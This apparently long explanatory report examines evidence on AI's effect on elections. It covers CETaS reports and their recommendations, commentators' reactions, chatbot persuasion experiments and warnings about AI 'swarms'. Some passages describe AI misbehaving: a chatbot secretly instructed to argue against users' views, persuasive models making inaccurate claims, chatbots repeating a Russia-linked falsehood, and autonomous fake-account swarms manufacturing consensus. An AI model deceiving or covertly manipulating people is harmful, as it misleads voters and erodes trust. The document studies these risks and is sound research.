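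The researchers can reply that they claimed only "early signs" and, in The Strategist, "early signals" of longer-term trends. Trust may decline too slowly to show up in a six-week campaign, and waiting for conclusive surveys could mean acting too late. The low volume of AI disinformation is also weaker evidence against damage to trust than against an effect on votes. People could suspect that Matlock was not real without ever seeing a deepfake, as long as they knew AI could produce a convincing picture of someone who did not exist.

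By November their wording was less modest. According to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*, they cited signs that AI-enabled threats "began to damage the health of democratic systems globally". Individual cases can't establish damage on a global scale.

Warnings about fakes may also spread suspicion, as CETaS recognised. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) quotes Babuta, the centre's director, as saying that malicious content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy". The word "equally" is a guess, but the German experiment gives the general point some support, since its quiz lowered trust just by showing readers how hard AI images are to spot. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that raising awareness of deepfakes can increase uncertainty and distrust. This is a problem for CETaS because its own reports,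 and the news stories about them, also raise awareness.

### What CETaS recommended

Many of the proposals in the November report respond to these problems. To reduce confusion, CETaS recommended provenance records, data embedded in a file to show where it came from and how it has changed. Government content would carry them automatically. The Elections Act 2022 already requires online campaign material to carry an imprint identifying it as election material, but it doesn't require campaigners to disclose digital editing. Stockwell asked the government to amend the Act so that an edited advert would carry a record of who had edited it and how.

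A provenance record might have helped settle doubts about Biden's address if the doubters had looked at it and trusted its issuer. Schiff and colleagues say that labels in general depend on similar conditions, and they warned in 2024 that tamper-proof watermarks were not yet achievable. A provenance record would have helped Matlock less, because if AI software had altered his photograph, the record would have confirmed the alteration without proving that he existed.

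CETaS proposed a review of defamation, privacy and electoral law to help people depicted in fakes. Journalists and fact-checkers can also spread a fake by exposing it, as the deepfake of the smirking Secret Service agent illustrated. Gilbert + Tobin report that CETaS therefore wanted industry bodies to give the media better guidance on when and how to cover disinformation, including advice not to link to it. CETaS also proposed a committee of senior officials, modelled on a Canadian protocol, with the power to warn the public about serious disinformation. The committee would need a high threshold for issuing a warning, since the warning could itself interfere with the election.

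CETaS also wanted compulsory lessons in digital literacy and critical thinking in primary and secondary schools, with materials for adults. Stockwell notes that very few people have used the resources already available, which helps to explain why the lessons would be compulsory. The German results suggest that pupils who learn only how easily AI can fool them may become more worried and slightly less trusting of everything, including good sources. But CETaS's proposal includes teaching people how to verify content, which would at least let them check what they doubt.

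Social media companies have been reducing outsiders' access to data on how people use their services. CETaS called for new legislation to guarantee trusted researchers access, which would address the weakness in its own evidence. Researchers could then estimate how many people had seen a fake, how widely a false accusation like the one against Matlock had spread, and whether abuse of a politician had risen after a deepfake appeared. They would still need surveys repeated over several years to establish whether trust was falling, and some way of telling how much of any fall was due to AI.

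## How commentators received the finding, and whether persuasion experiments undercut it

Most people who wrote about the CETaS papers emphasized one half of the papers' position, and hardly anyone mentioned Swatton. Writers who thought the alarm about AI was excessive cited the lack of a measurable effect on election results, while the trade press led with the harm to public debate.

### Which half each commentator took up

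Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, cited the May report in a 2024 article for MIT Technology Review, written with Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay, which also appeared in GovTech as *Is the Impact of AI on the Election Being Overblown?* The three used the count of 19 elections with AI interference, and the comparison with polls, as evidence that early predictions were far too alarmist. Like TechInformed, they treated all the elections in the sample as already held. They also warned that people might lose confidence in elections because they believed AI was having a large effect. They saw this as a reason to tone down warnings about AI, whereas CETaS also used it to argue for new safeguards. They credited the Turing's "researchers" without naming any.

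VICE discussed Stockwell's September paper and was much blunter, saying that AI propaganda was still too bad to make much difference. It extended this verdict to the American election, which the paper had not covered, by relying on the News Literacy Project. The project had found generative AI in only 6% of about 1,000 catalogued examples of misinformation about the presidential race. VICE added that this 6% "didn't fool anybody", which a count of examples can't establish. It left out Stockwell's worries about trust and named no author.

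The Turing's announcement of the September paper mentioned both the lack of a measurable effect and the concerns about trust. The security engineer Alec Muffett, in *Alan Turing Institute*, joked that the Home Office and "safety lobbyists" would be urging the institute to "Look Harder" within a week, mocking people who he thought wanted a threat to exist. But the CETaS researchers also wanted to investigate further, which is why they kept asking for data from social media platforms.

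The emphasis changed with the November report. UKTN's *AI content ‘amplified harmful narratives’ in ‘year of elections’, report claims* opened with conspiracy theories that AI content had amplified, before explaining that CETaS could not show an effect on results. It quoted only Stockwell. Gilbert + Tobin gave more space to the evidence on both points, and were the only one of these commentators to name Swatton, in a list of the report's authors. They read the report as a checklist for Australia, which they said was still struggling to limit the influence of money on politics and was heading into its 2025 election with few, if any, of the safeguards CETaS wanted.

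Helen Margetts, in *The AI election that wasn't*, reached a similar position to CETaS without discussing any of its papers. She was the Turing's director for public policy as well as an Oxford professor, so hers was not an outside view. Writing about the British election, she found little evidence that people had seen very harmful deepfakes and was more worried about the hype. She also cited research finding that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual voters were no more persuasive than its best general message. But her full title ended with "yet", and she noted that the tools for a flood of propaganda already existed.

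The two-part view has since become common among researchers. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters feel about a particular candidate.

### Why Simon and Altay expected little effect

In their 2025 essay, Simon and Altay tried to explain why AI had made so little difference, beginning with how people choose whom to vote for. Many voters form an attachment to a party early in life and judge later information through it. Class, education and social identity also shape their choices. A fake recording of a candidate therefore mostly reaches people who already have an opinion of that candidate.

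Even professional campaigners struggle to change such opinions. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet research on political advertising usually finds tiny effects. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which gave the same average. In another study, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates. If professional campaigns persuade so few people, inexpensive AI fakes probably won't persuade many more.

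A message also has to reach voters before it can persuade them. AI can multiply the number of posts, but it doesn't give people more time to read them, so many of the extra posts compete for the same attention. Campaigners might try to compensate by tailoring messages to individuals, but Simon and Altay found only limited evidence that this works.

Simon and Altay had been sceptical since 2023, so the 2024 elections were a fair test of their reasoning, and they turned out much as it implied.

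But Simon and Altay go further than CETaS, arguing that the same obstacles should make people sceptical of claims that AI will upend elections "in the years to come". CETaS made no such forecast, and Stockwell warned against complacency. Simon and Altay also describe the alarm as part of a cycle of panics about new technology, and think it distracts from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

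Their forecast assumes that AI persuasion will keep working roughly as campaign advertising does, but a chatbot, unlike an advert, can respond when someone disagrees with it.

### What chatbots can do in a conversation

Two papers published in late 2025, in *Nature* and *Science*, gave this objection some weight. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the *Nature* study, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, according to Brewminate, and chatbots in similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted ratings of candidates by about ten points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions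 by flooding voters* notes that even the American effect was considerably larger than strategists usually see from video adverts.

These are points on a 100-point scale of support, not percentage points of the vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

The *Science* study came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. According to Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, the study's main result is that chatbots persuade mostly by packing their arguments with information, and that personalising the message helps only a little. Some of the most persuasive models were also among the least accurate.

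Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, including Margetts, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

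The AI raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching from a tool built around the same AI, the debaters reached 9.7. They matched the AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

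Speed mattered because it let the AI make more claims. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. So a campaigner may lose little persuasive power by lying, which makes these experiments more relevant to disinformation than their subject suggests.

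In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p. The money was real, but the stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type to strangers instead of talking face to face.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the spring would therefore do little for a candidate in the autumn, though one in the final week of the campaign might do much more.

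### From a conversation to a vote

An argument can change a vote only if the voter hears it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these the "receive" and "accept" steps. Most persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. Simon made this point about the AI Security Institute's study, and added that people would learn to discount chatbots as they already discount politicians they distrust. That prediction has less support so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

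Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Simon and Altay cite Kalla's earlier work on campaigning. The team built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept using the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

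The researchers put the results in electoral terms by treating support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a slight effect.

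The covert chatbot rarely got a chance to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered any mention of the policy. The researchers then gave everybody in the study an economic news story and suggested topics about money, but 40% of the covert group still never came across the subject. It came up this rarely even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy that touches on jobs, bills and AI.

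Even among people who received the covert message, Velez and colleagues estimated that its effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The passing mentions of basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

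The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If the 21 points faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about three would remain after ten months. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because even among people who had an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, that argument had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

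The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be more persuasive. But voters hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income, so covert persuasion in a national election would probably be even harder.

Reach matters because a campaign's overall effect is the average shift among the people it reaches multiplied by their share of the electorate. Suppose a campaign got 2% of the electorate to sit through a conversation as effective as the open one. A 21-point shift among those people would change overall support by about 0.4 points, ignoring any fading and any similar effort by the other side. That could decide a very close race, but few others.

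### Inferring the future from 2024

The persuasion experiments and CETaS's finding about 2024 can both be right. The experiments measure what chatbots can do when somebody sets up the conversation, while CETaS looked for signs that AI-made disinformation had changed real election results.

The experiments cast more doubt on the forecast. Simon and Altay based it on party loyalty, weak persuasion and limited reach. The assumption of weak persuasion no longer holds for conversations with AI, and the assumption of party loyalty looks less solid. Among participants in the Hackenburg experiments who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it. The argument now rests mostly on limited reach, which depends on people's habits, and those can change much faster than party loyalty.

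The *Nature* study's American experiment took place before the 2024 election, so chatbots could already move opinions in the year that CETaS studied. The lack of a measurable effect that year may partly reflect how little anybody used chatbots to persuade voters, and it is weak evidence about an election in which campaigns use them heavily.

Political conversations are still a small share of chatbot use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. Velez and colleagues also cite an article from that month in which Simon called AI a "worryingly-good persuader" but advised readers not to panic. They agree with him that everyday use offers few openings for persuasion. But a small share of a large number of conversations can involve many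 voters, and campaigns can start conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point to reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

Voters can also get disinformation from chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Somebody who asked about Talarico could have received the false claim from a source they trusted, without seeing the video. The case doesn't show that anybody changed their vote, but the result resembles the data poisoning that Stockwell described in 2025.

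Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology was.

### The swarm warning and the reply

Some researchers think AI could get around the problem of reach by joining the conversations people already have. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember what has happened, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions, with little human supervision. Maria Ressa, who gave the "Armageddon" speech in 2023, is a co-author.

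Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. Accounts in a swarm could each write differently, join a community, win followers and slowly introduce an opinion, while liking and repeating each other's posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people often take cues more from what their peers seem to think than from evidence, so a false appearance of agreement could change minds without a long argument. A swarm could create that appearance as astroturfing does, but with far more convincing fake people. It could also harass a politician or journalist with thousands of different messages that looked spontaneous.

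Schroeder and colleagues cite an example that helps the sceptics' case. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder's team responds that human operators were expensive and slow, and that AI removes those limits. Removing them would let a campaign post more but might not widen its audience, and Simon and Altay's point about scarce attention applies to a swarm as much as to any other source. Platforms also have some reason to intervene, because users may leave if they think they are talking to machines.

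Schroeder and colleagues call their predicted harms "conditional claims" and acknowledge that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news. Co-author Jonas Kunst likewise says in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), "We're not predicting outcomes".

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a later paper on Africa, describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging and suggests that AI may struggle to run an operation alone in languages for which it has little training data. For now, it seems more plausible that AI would supply the volume and people would supply the local knowledge and credibility. The paper also calls for researchers to define observable signs of a swarm, such as persistence and coordination. Researchers who count only viral items could easily miss a swarm.
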